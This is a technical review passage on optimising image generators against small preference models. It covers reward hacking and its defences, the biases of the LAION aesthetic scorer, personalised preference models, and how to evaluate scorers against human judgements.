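Kang and colleagues also measured diversity, as the average difference between pairs of generated images on a scale based on human similarity judgements. SEIKO scored 0.24 with resampled surrogates and 0.32 with the feature-based bonus, compared with 0.44 for policy-gradient training, so a bonus for unfamiliar outputs had not kept the images varied. Their own method, SQDF, scored 0.53 and 0.54 with the same kinds of surrogate and bonus. The loss of variety therefore seems to come from how SEIKO updates the generator between questions rather than from how it chooses the questions.

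## What goes wrong when a generator is optimised against a small preference model?

SEIKO's loss of variety is a fairly mild side effect of training a generator to score highly. Reward hacking, where the score rises but quality doesn't, is more serious. Score and quality can also diverge without any training, when a preference model only picks the highest-scoring of several images.

### Picking the best of 100

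Suppose each image's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 100 images by score then has an expected score of about 3.5 but an expected quality of only about 1.8. A perfect judge would pick an image with an expected quality of 2.5. In general,

expected quality = m / √(1 + v)

where v is the variance of the error and m is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard Gaussian (2.5 for n = 100). With 10,000 images, the expected score rises to 5.4 and the expected quality to 2.7. The gap between the two grows, but selecting from more images still gives a better image.

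That changes if some errors are large and systematic. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a purple haze, and the preference model always gives such images a score of 10 although their quality is −3.

| Images to choose from | Average score of the pick | Average quality of the pick | Average quality if no image had the haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | −1.1 | 2.3 |
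| 10,000 | 10.0 | −3.0 | 2.7 |

The haze rarely appears among ten images, but among 10,000 it appears almost every time, and a hazy image then always scores highest. As the number of images grows, quality rises and then falls, while the score keeps rising.

### The same curve in language models

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human annotators. The researchers trained proxy reward models of various sizes on its judgements, then optimised language models against the proxies. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

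gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the tuned language model and the original, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is 2.7 times as far, or 7.4 times as far in KL divergence. If the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of 10, further training would therefore have cancelled the whole gain by 74.

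The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score from that size. They also varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy but, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they found no explicit law for the effect of that number. This gap matters to anyone with a small preference model, because they lack labels. The 2026 paper studies how far one can optimise given the preference data.

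Other later work showed that the problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) applied the same formula to methods like DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score, and found that it described the results well. D3PO may therefore face the same risk, although these experiments covered only language models.

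### What few labels, a small model and gradients add

Fewer labels determine less of the preference model's score. Suppose a rater has judged 512 images of roses, all with ordinary colours. The labels contain almost no information about extreme saturation, so the model might by accident add 0.1 points for each unit of it. This hardly matters among ordinary images, whose saturation differs by a unit or so, but a generator that raises saturation by 30 units gains three points and produces garish roses. This explanation is an inference, since none of the image studies below varied the number of labels to see how hacking changed.

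The effects of small capacity have been measured in language models. In addition to Gao and colleagues' results on proxy size, Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A small preference model for images might rely on colour and smoothness in the same way, but that is again an inference. However, a small model is less likely to overfit a few labels.

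Gradients let a generator reach scores that selection would almost never find. If scores are Gaussian, a score six standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in a billion images, but a series of gradient steps could reach it from a single starting point.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier hypothesis that direct gradients make hacking easier than policy gradients do. The best available comparison, in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025), doesn't clearly support it. Shen, Li and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator with 12 billion parameters, on scores from HPSv2.1. Trained annotators rated images for 500 prompts, with five ratings per prompt.

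| Method | Use of the score | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent for realism | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned generator | None | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | Direct gradient | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | Direct gradient | 0.296 | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | Policy gradient | 0.297 | 5.3% | 3.7% |
| SRPO | Gradient of a difference between two scores | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

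The three ordinary methods raised the score but lowered the share of excellent images. One direct-gradient method lowered that share more than the policy gradient did, and the other lowered it less.

It also seems to matter which denoising steps the training changes. In a separate test with PickScore, annotators looked for images that were too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. They found clearly more of them after training on only the last quarter of the noise levels than after training on the first quarter. Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Explore or Converge?* that this is because the structure of an image is largely fixed by the last quarter, so further optimisation mainly exaggerates local detail.

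### What hacked images look like

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on scores from DiNa-LRM, their latent scorer. By step 780, the generator was adding people who weren't in the prompt, and it drifted towards animation when the prompt didn't call for realism. DiNa-LRM tended to give higher scores to images with people. In such long runs, scores from PickScore, which they had kept out of training as a check, stopped rising or fell.

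A rater might find nothing wrong with one of these images on its own, because an illustration of a street with somebody walking by is not a bad picture. The problem becomes obvious only when somebody compares the image with the prompt or looks through many images together.

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which adjusts a frozen generator's noise using gradients, to raise the aesthetic score of an image of a fly. The score rose, but the fly disappeared. The aesthetic scorer doesn't take the prompt as input, so it didn't penalise the missing fly. When they rewarded darkness instead, DNO produced an almost black picture without the white cat in the prompt.

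Hong and colleagues studied the problem more systematically by training Janus-Pro, an image generator, on each of four rewards: HPSv2, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a multimodal language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and HPSv2 together with the detector. Training on HPSv2 made the images vivid and over-saturated, and they matched the prompt less well. Training on the detector or the language model produced simple scenes built around the requested objects, with lower aesthetic scores. All four rewards led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

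How much harm this does depends on how good the generator is to begin with. GPT-4o graded the realism of images on the WISE benchmark. Training on HPSv2 lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, but raised it from 0.355 to 0.452 for the 1-billion-parameter version. The smaller model's images were so poor that training on even a flawed reward improved them, at least in GPT-4o's judgement.

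### KL penalties

The standard defence is a KL penalty, which keeps the tuned generator close to the original. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

p(x) ∝ p_0(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where p_0 is the original generator's distribution and r is the score. Take the purple haze again, and let hazy images score 2 points more than all the others. They start at 0.1% of images. With β = 1, training raises their share to 0.7%, and with β = 0.2, to 96%. A strong penalty therefore keeps rare faults rare. It does the same to rare images that deserve their high scores, because true quality appears nowhere in the formula.

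Some evidence suggests that the penalty helps. Liu and colleagues found that both the penalty and limits on the size of each update delayed hacking. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports that training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore raised its PickScore from 22.34 to 23.41 without a penalty and to 23.31 with one. ImageReward, which was not used in training, ended slightly higher with the penalty (1.28 versus 1.24). In another of the paper's tests, a penalty that adapts during training reduced the number of blank white backgrounds while the reward stayed high.

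Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) are more sceptical in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*. They found that the KL penalty mainly changes how long hacking takes. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, the images showed similar faults. They compared the images by eye, but Gao and colleagues had found much the same in language models, where the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably improving the gold score. If both are right, a KL penalty has roughly the same effect as stopping earlier.

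MIRA, a newer version of the penalty from Zhai and colleagues, applies it to the images instead of the noise. DNO limits how far the noise can move, but a tiny change in noise can produce a very different image. MIRA estimates how far the distribution of images has moved from the generator's denoising outputs. The estimate can be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, so it is only a rough guide. By an independent measure, the distance from the original generator's images was 0.063 with MIRA and 0.281 with DNO.

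In a study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The figure was 55.8% on SDXL with a different reward.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares several reward models to find the images whose scores look suspicious, about 10% of each batch. It penalises only those images, so that training can change the rest freely. It also updates the reference generator from time to time, because a fixed one increasingly holds training back as the generator improves.

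### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

The members of an ensemble often disagree about outputs unlike any in the training data. A pessimistic score turns this disagreement into a penalty:

pessimistic score = average score − k · standard deviation

If the preference model scores an ordinary rose 0.7 ± 0.05 and a hazy one 0.9 ± 0.4, subtracting k times the uncertainty with k = 1 gives 0.65 and 0.5, so the ordinary rose now ranks higher. SEIKO instead adds an uncertainty bonus, which makes sense when the rater is about to judge the new outputs. A penalty makes sense when nobody will judge them.

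Yoon and colleagues' product of five reward models is also pessimistic, but they used it only to guide sampling, which applies less optimisation pressure than hundreds of training steps do.

GARDO avoids training an ensemble by using two existing scorers, the LAION aesthetic scorer and ImageReward, as a check on the reward that it optimises. For each image, it computes

suspicion = share of the batch beaten on the optimised reward − average share beaten on the other two

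An image that beats 95% of the batch on the optimised reward but only 40% on the others gets a value of 0.55, the difference between the two. The images with the highest values receive the KL penalty. He, Ye and colleagues report that penalising these images is enough to prevent reward hacking in their experiments.

Like choosing questions by disagreement, all these methods can fail when the reward models share an error, which may come from their common labels or pretrained features. If every brightly coloured rose among the labelled images happened to be good, every member of an ensemble can learn that bright colours are good. Their scores for a garish rose then agree, so the pessimistic score does not penalise it.

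In the best-of-100 example, averaging the scores of five models with independent errors cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.2 and raises the expected quality of the pick from 1.8 to 2.3. If half of the error variance is common to all five, averaging cuts the variance only to 0.6 and raises the expected quality only to 2.0. Adding more such models could not raise it above 2.05.

Using different kinds of scorer should help, but they can share weaknesses. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair with a clean image and a visibly structurally flawed one for the same prompt, and compared the scores.

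| Scorer | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Faulty image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Multimodal language model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| LAION aesthetic scorer | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 |

These totals don't show whether the scorers were wrong about the same pairs. But none of the eight reliably gave the faulty image a lower score, so training the generator against a combination of them would do little to make it draw limbs correctly. Both scorers that GARDO uses as a check are in the table, and one of them gave the faulty image the higher score in more than half of the pairs, so GARDO could miss this kind of fault.

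Subtracting two scores can remove an error they share, which averaging cannot do. Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, scores the same image twice with the same reward model, once with a wanted description such as "realistic" added to the prompt and once with an unwanted one, and trains on the difference. HPSv2 tends to give reddish images higher scores, but redness raises both scores, so its effect largely cancels out. SRPO left the HPSv2.1 score unchanged at 0.289, while the share of images that annotators rated excellent overall rose from 5.3% to 29.4%. The method works only for qualities that someone can name and that the reward model recognises. With the uncommon style word "cyberpunk", it produced grid-like artifacts.

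### Several rewards at once

Training on several rewards can help when one reward penalises the shortcut that another encourages. Liang and colleagues trained generators on GenEval scores and often got the right objects with no background. Adding HPSv2.1 as a reward restored the background. Reward hacking became milder and started later, but it still became dominant if training ran long enough.

Combining rewards slows progress on each one. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, training on GenEval alone reached 0.976, and training on HPSv2.1 alone reached 0.364. Training on both together with a CLIP reward, for the same number of iterations, reached 0.924 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1.

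Hong and colleagues found that combining HPSv2 with the object detector made training steadier, but the images still had unnatural colours and distorted objects. Shen and colleagues object more generally to mixing rewards. They argue that combining a reward that favours dark images with one that favours saturated images compromises between the two biases without removing either.

A more promising idea is to add a reward that targets the specific fault the other rewards miss. Hong and colleagues did this with about 200 images labelled as clean or containing artifacts. They asked a vision-language model whether an image contains artifacts and used the probability of "no" as the reward. They trained no network, but used the labels in an automatic search for better wording of the question. This reward picked the clean image in about 80% of the 202 pairs.

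Adding this reward to HPSv2 raised the realism of the larger Janus-Pro's images from 0.475 to 0.661, above the untuned generator's 0.547. The aesthetic grade fell from 0.653 to 0.582, probably because the colours were less exaggerated. A few hundred labels can therefore help guard against a fault once someone has noticed it, even if they are too few to define everything that makes an image good.

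### Stopping early

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), Ba, Zhang and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP's measure of how well an image matches its prompt, and tracked two human-preference scores that were not used in training. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and neither preference score had fallen by even 0.1%. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, but the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. Stopping early, at 200 steps, would have kept almost half of the CLIP gain with almost no drop in the preference scores.

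Liang and colleagues also recommend early stopping as a safeguard. Ba and colleagues object that it does not address the cause of the problem. They argue that the highest score a good image can reach varies by prompt. A loss that pushes every image towards the same high target therefore pushes some past the score a good image could reach, and the generator can get them there only by taking a shortcut. By the same reasoning, no single stopping point suits every prompt.

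One alternative is to generate many images for each prompt before training and use the best combinations of scores among them as that prompt's target. Because less accurate reward models may be easier to hack, a vision-language model checks for the first signs of collapse. If it finds them, the system drops the reward responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. In human evaluations, the method won nearly 80% of comparisons.

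### New labels from the rater

The defences so far don't change the flawed preference model, but new labels can correct it. Once training has made the purple haze common, the next batch will contain plenty of examples for the rater to mark as bad. Similarly, Yoon and colleagues' later rounds of labelling supplied the faces that their first reward model had missed.

New labels don't always help for long, as Ye and Benton found with their short stories. They also help only if the rater notices the fault and counts it against the image, and a rare fault may not appear in a batch at all. A rater checking only for a single blue rose may keep accepting pictures while their style drifts towards animation.

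The image studies in this section kept their reward models fixed during training, so they don't show how well fresh human labels would work compared with the other defences.

### When a rough surrogate may be good enough

The same fact limits what these studies can prove about small preference models. They train for hundreds or thousands of steps against a fixed reward, often one for general attractiveness. But there are good reasons to think a rough surrogate would be enough for a person who wants blue roses, trains briefly and labels every batch.

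Random errors do fairly little harm. By the formula for selection, a scorer whose error variance is three times the variance in quality still achieves half the improvement of a perfect judge. But a large systematic error ruins the result if the search runs long enough to find it. In the purple haze example, choosing from ten images did almost no harm, and the serious damage came between 100 and 1,000 images.

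The evidence from short runs fits this. When Liu and colleagues trained for only 150 steps, the DiNa-LRM score and PickScore rose together, with no obvious hacking. That run also used a different training method from the one that reached step 780, so the number of steps may not be the whole explanation. In another test, Zhai and colleagues compared MIRA, which uses gradient search with a special penalty, with picking the best of 50 images by aesthetic score, giving both the same computing time. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images in only 53% of comparisons. With 45 prompts, that is not a clear difference, so simple selection did about as well.

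Frequent labelling also helps, because the preference model only has to be right about the generator's current outputs. HERO scores only images that the rater has just judged, so the generator cannot exploit wrong scores on images the rater hasn't seen.

A narrow goal should also be safer than a general one, because it can be fully met. Once nearly every image shows one blue rose in a vase, a good/bad classifier scores them all close to 1, and further training can barely raise the scores. But some training methods remove this protection. GRPO, the policy-gradient method used in Liu and colleagues' long run, subtracts the mean score of a group of images and divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 therefore produce exactly the same update signals as scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The generator keeps getting equally strong updates from differences that are mostly error,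 so someone still has to decide when the roses are good enough and stop training.

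## Whose judgement does a small preference model represent?

A preference model represents the people who labelled its training data. Someone training a model on their own blue roses wants this, but it becomes a problem when other people use the model as a general measure of quality. The best-documented case is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor (LAP), the aesthetic scorer that replaced a human rater in the tests of SEIKO and SQDF.

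### How one scorer got its taste

LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets. Its founder, a German high-school teacher, wanted to pick the attractive images out of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes training several small models to predict how much people would say they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The first was a linear model on CLIP embeddings, trained on 5,000 rated images.

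In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used public traces, including an unlisted ten-minute video, to reconstruct how the final version was made. Schuhmann tried several designs and kept a simple network because its results looked best to him. He also relied on his own taste when he decided to include each of three datasets once.

LAP then selected about 1.2 billion images with a score of at least 4.5, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on them. Researchers often fine-tune generators on the roughly 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5. They also use LAP to grade generated images, so the same taste can shape both a generator's training data and its scores.

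| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Average ratings per image | 210.1 | 1.2 | 1.48 |
| Source of the images | A photography competition site | AI generators | LAION-5B |
| Raters | Members of that site | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings in the Simulacra set.

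These people had very unequal influence. AVA contains over 99% of all the ratings, but LAP learned from one average score per image, so AVA supplied only 60% of the training examples. One volunteer's rating of a Simulacra image counted as much as the average of about 200 votes on a photograph. If the 50 volunteers' share of the images matches their share of the ratings, they determined about 30% of the scores that LAP learned from.

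The three datasets also measured different things. Members of the competition site judged photographs against a theme, and photographs on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. LAP may therefore have learned to give frightening pictures lower scores, however good they are.

LAION acknowledged some of these limits. Schuhmann asked for volunteers to improve the model, and *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde*, by Thoukydidis and hlky, calls the model's training datasets limited.

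### What the audit measured

Taylor and colleagues ran LAP on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and on 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly modern western art. They counted the images that scored at least 6.5.

| Group | Images | Scored 6.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Museum: European paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
| Museum: Asian art | 30,597 | 60 |
| Museum: European sculpture and decorative arts | 37,709 | 1 |
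| Museum: Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |
| Museum: Islamic art | 13,054 | 0 |
| Museum: Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 0 |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 |
| WikiArt: portraits | 14,112 | 693 |
| WikiArt: landscapes | 13,358 | 505 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |
| WikiArt: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
| WikiArt: Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |

Only 177 museum images reached the threshold, including 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. On WikiArt, cityscapes did best, but two French painters of city scenes, Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, account for 376 high-scoring works. If all of these are cityscapes, about 4% of other painters' cityscapes reached the threshold, which is close to the rate for landscapes.

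Among the LAION images, the researchers found that captions mentioning women were over-represented above the threshold and captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. The words "woman" and "women" appeared in 15,706 high-scoring captions, "gay" in 102, "transgender" in 9 and "non-binary" in none.

Taylor and colleagues also caution that similar relative figures can come from very different totals. Words for white people and for Latin American people were equally under-represented, but they appeared in 9,617 and 26 high-scoring captions respectively. They add that people rarely mention in a caption that someone is white, so the captions can't show how LAP scores pictures of white people.

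### What the audit infers

Taylor and colleagues interpret these results as reflecting a realist, an imperial and a male "gaze". The evidence for a realist bias is strong. A taste for recognisable scenes seems to fit the results better than their narrower suggestion that LAP measures photorealism, because Impressionist works passed the threshold nearly as often as Realist ones (4.9% and 5.9%).

The evidence for a cultural bias is weaker because the museum's departments differ in medium as well as culture. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that LAP's tendency to score flat, figurative pictures higher may partly explain the gap. European sculpture and decorative arts scored almost as low as African art, and Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score of all 19 departments. Comparing paintings only with other paintings would help separate the two explanations. Whatever the reason, a filter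 set at 6.5 would remove nearly all the museum's non-western art except Japanese prints.

As for the male gaze, the captions show that pictures described as showing women pass the filter more often, but not how those pictures portray women. The blog post *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) provides some independent support for this measurement, quoting a finding that LAP strongly favours images of women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures.

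Taylor and colleagues attribute the biases to the raters, who they believe are mainly English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. This is plausible, but they infer the raters' backgrounds from the websites and documentation, and they didn't retrain LAP without one of the datasets to see which bias disappeared.

### How an average hides disagreement

Better sampling of raters would not solve the whole problem. Suppose 60% of people always prefer style A and 40% always prefer style B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives A a lead of

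log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The lead would be the same if everyone were nearly indifferent and chose A six times out of ten. The score indicates a mild preference in both cases, although nobody's preference is mild in the first case.

Training then exaggerates the lead. If the generator starts with equal shares of A and B, the formula for training with a KL penalty of weight β gives

share of A = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.41 / β))

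The share of images in style A is 60% for β = 1, 88% for β = 0.2 and 98% for β = 0.1. Selecting the highest-scoring image from a set has the same effect. If A always scores higher, the best of eight images is in style A 99.6% of the time.

Keeping a random 60/40 mix isn't a full remedy either, because people then get the style they prefer in 0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 52% of cases, compared with 60% if the generator only makes A. The mix does sometimes give the minority the style they prefer, but a generator can satisfy everyone only if it has information about who is asking.

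Averaged ratings can also favour a style that is nobody's favourite. If 60% of people prefer style A, 40% prefer style B, and everyone gives their preferred style an 8 and the other a 3, then A averages 6.0 and B averages 5.0. A bland style that everyone rates 6.5 would score higher than both.

Experiments with real reward models show similar narrowing. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that optimising images against HPS and ImageReward made pictures of diverse people converge on White subjects. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that models trained on human comparisons tend to give attractive faces higher scores. ImageReward was less affected, possibly because its labelling instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. If so, a model's scores depend on the instructions raters receive as well as on who the raters are.

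An average taste can even override an explicit request. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a prompt for a badly lit, noisy picture. HPSv3 scored an image that complied at 0.17 and a conventionally attractive one, made without that request, at 11.56. They also describe HPSv3's annotators as a narrow group. Nearly 89% were aged 18 to 40, and to qualify they had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time.

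### One model per person

The most direct alternative is to train a separate model for each person. HERO does this, and from the same prompt, one of its two raters got green mountains and the other got snowy ones. But each new person has to start labelling from scratch and needs their own tuned generator.

*ViPer* (2024) tuned a copy of Stable Diffusion for each of four simulated users. It reports that this took a lot of compute and was prone to reward hacking. In severe cases, the generator ignored the prompt and kept producing the same high-scoring images. The reward was the CLIP similarity between the image and a written description of the user's taste, so a preference model trained on the user's own labels might behave differently.

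### A shared model with a small personal part

Most recent systems use data from many people to learn what images have in common, and learn only a little from each individual. Bai and colleagues fit 50 weights for each person. Two other systems need fewer labels from a new user than theirs does.

For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 generated images, with 15 people rating each image. Their model, PAMELA, learns an embedding for every person in the training set. A new user rates 15 images, and the system finds the five training users with the most similar taste and blends their embeddings. The model also uses personal details such as age and gender.

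*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) uses a vision-language model that needs no training for each user, though at 7 billion parameters it is not small. The model writes out likely reasons for a person's past choices, derives criteria from them and applies these to new images. Lee, Heo and Lee tested it on Pick-a-Pic and on PIGBench, their own set of rankings from 75 users.

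| System and test | Labels per person | Best shared model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic | 31–60 choices | 69.3% | 77.1% |
| Maerten and colleagues, new users | 15 ratings | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| Lee and colleagues, Pick-a-Pic | 8 choices | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, PIGBench | 5–15 rankings of four images | 67.9% | 84.9% |

The figures show how often each model predicted a person's preference between two images. They aren't comparable across rows because the users and image pairs differ.

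Bai and colleagues' comparison is the cleanest because both versions use the same kind of scorer and training data. Personal weights added 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in all four groups of users, including those with only 11–20 training choices. The large gain on PIGBench is less certain because Lee and colleagues removed image sets on which people seemed unlikely to disagree, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test of only about 100 comparisons.

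In the test by Maerten and colleagues, the shared model is HPSv3, which had different training data, so personalisation may not explain the whole two-point gain. They also report a stricter test that used only pairs on which users disagreed. Any model with a single score for everyone gets about 50% on these. PAMELA reached 61.4% for people in its training set, who had supplied about 320 ratings each on average, and 55.2% for new users with 15 ratings. Fifteen labels therefore reveal something about individual taste, but not much. (LAP, incidentally, predicted individual preferences in the main test only 51.1% of the time.)

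To test whether people prefer images optimised for them, Maerten and colleagues used PAMELA to choose among rewritten prompts for six of its training users, then collected 7,650 comparisons. On the Elo scale used in chess, images optimised for the person judging scored 1065, images optimised for somebody else 1038, and unoptimised images 1016. These scores imply that people would choose an image optimised for them over one optimised for somebody else about 54% of the time, and over an unoptimised one about 57% of the time. Roughly half of the improvement also appeared when images were optimised for somebody else. Images optimised for HPSv3 scored 959, below the unoptimised ones.

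A personal model that predicts someone's choices accurately may still describe their taste incorrectly. Bai and colleagues created artificial users with known weights on five existing scores and fitted a model to 100 choices from each. For one user, the model correctly predicted 89% of new choices, but it gave PickScore a weight of 0.44 instead of the true 0.22, and CLIP similarity 0.17 instead of 0.24. Several of the scores tend to rise and fall together, so different weights can produce nearly the same ranking. Designers should therefore be careful about telling users what their weights mean.

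Fixed personal weights also do not reflect changes in a person's priorities, which Yan and Cheng say can depend on the task and the images already generated.

### Predicting the spread of opinion

A model could also predict how much people will disagree by outputting the expected share of raters giving each score from 1 to 10, instead of one average. An image that everyone rates 6 has the same average as one that half rate 2 and half rate 10, but the distributions are different. A system could then show people both styles instead of dropping one.

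An ensemble doesn't do this job, because disagreement among its members reflects a lack of labels, not a split in opinion.

The main obstacle is data, because a single rating per image contains no information about spread. AVA has enough votes per image to measure it, and its creators published the full distributions. They found that photographs with a wide spread tended to be unconventional, for example in photographic technique. LAP's training discarded this information by averaging the votes. There is little evidence yet on how well a small model could predict the spread for generated images. Even a perfect prediction of the spread would not show whether a particular user would rate an image high or low.

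### Choosing a taste openly

A developer can also pick one taste and say so. Black Forest Labs describes its generator *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* as "opinionated", with a distinctive look that avoids oversaturated textures. According to the company, it outperforms earlier open models in human preference tests, so a definite style can still be popular. The three disability organisations that trained their own scorers made a similar choice on a smaller scale, as each model represents a named community through one representative.

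Taylor and colleagues favour descriptive measures over another attempt at a universal measure of aesthetics. With a photorealism score, users know what they are getting and can decide whether they want it. Raters must still be chosen, but they have a narrower question to answer.

### Is a shared standard good enough for defects?

One reply is that much of what people want from an image generator isn't a matter of taste. If the prompt asks for one blue rose, everyone would count a second rose or garbled letters on the vase as errors. A shared model could score images for such errors, and a personal model would then only need to score style.

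People seem to agree more about whether an image matches its prompt than about whether it is good. *Template-Based Text-to-Image Alignment for Language Accessibility* (2025) measured agreement among four experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.379 for the match between text and image and 0.013 for image quality. An alpha of 0.379 is low, but *EvalMuse-40K* (2024) found that annotators' scores for this match differed by less than one point for 75% of images.

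The evidence on visual defects is more mixed. Parthasarathy and colleagues found lower agreement on artifacts and style than on the other attributes. They attribute this to raters often marking these two as not relevant, which left fewer usable answers. Each image pair also had only one rater, so they measured agreement across generators instead of on the same images.

*Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that annotators varied less when they marked the faulty regions of an image than when they gave it an overall score for realism.

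Annotators can miss even errors that are nearly objective. *TangPoetryBench* (2026) tests image generators on illustrating classical Chinese poems, and one possible fault is that the poem's text appears in the picture. Annotators flagged 33 images for this, but a careful check confirmed only 21 of them and found 20 more that the annotators had missed. The researchers had to check the images one by one to settle on one correct label for each.

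A shared model for defects is therefore reasonable if its labels come from specific questions and careful checking. It also has to take the prompt into account, since some people want the "defect". Taylor and colleagues note that artists often enjoy the glitches of image generators. Someone who asks for a blurred, badly lit rose should get one, even though most people would prefer a sharp one.

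## How can one check that a small preference model still agrees with people?

The usual check is to keep some human judgements out of training and count how often the preference model predicts them. On a pairwise choice, the model is right if it gives the chosen output the higher score, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Accuracy on good/bad labels is harder to interpret, because if 35% of blue-rose images are good, a model that calls every image bad is right 65% of the time. Pairing each good image with a bad one and checking whether the good one scores higher brings the accuracy of guessing back to 50%.

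Random flips in the held-out labels lower measured accuracy by pulling it towards 50%, just as they do preference rates. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a perfect model scores 80%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%. At the 23% flip rate estimated for ImageReward's annotators, a perfect model would score 77%.

Accuracy also depends on the mix of easy and hard pairs. A preference model that gets 98% of easy pairs right and 55% of hard ones scores 76.5% on an even mix. Training the generator removes the easy pairs, such as those in which one image lacks a vase, so accuracy on new images falls even though the preference model hasn't changed.

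### The same scorer on different benchmarks

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) is a test built only from hard pairs of outputs from recent generators. Nine multimodal language models compared the outputs, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators judged each remaining pair. After the researchers dropped ties, near-ties and pairs with wide disagreement, 1,000 text-to-image pairs remained, with 95.3% agreement between annotators.

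The table compares accuracy on these pairs with accuracy on two older collections. Feng and colleagues measured the first four scorers on the older collections. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that received only instructions.

| Scorer | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.7% | 54.0% |
| PickScore | 79.4% | 65.7% | 58.6% |
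| HPSv2 | 82.6% | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.0% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not reported | 76.6% | 75.1% |

HPSv2's accuracy drops from 83% on the dataset its makers built alongside it to little better than guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that the older scorers, which learned from images made by earlier generators, don't transfer well to newer ones. The filter also lowers scores because it removes pairs that most automatic judges get right. It probably lowers the scores of the nine models used for filtering the most, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was not one of them.

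Judges also did worse when both images came from the same generator. Gemini 3 Pro matched the annotators on 79.7% of pairs from different generators but only 70.4% of pairs from the same one. A person tuning one generator to draw roses has only same-generator pairs, which are harder to judge.

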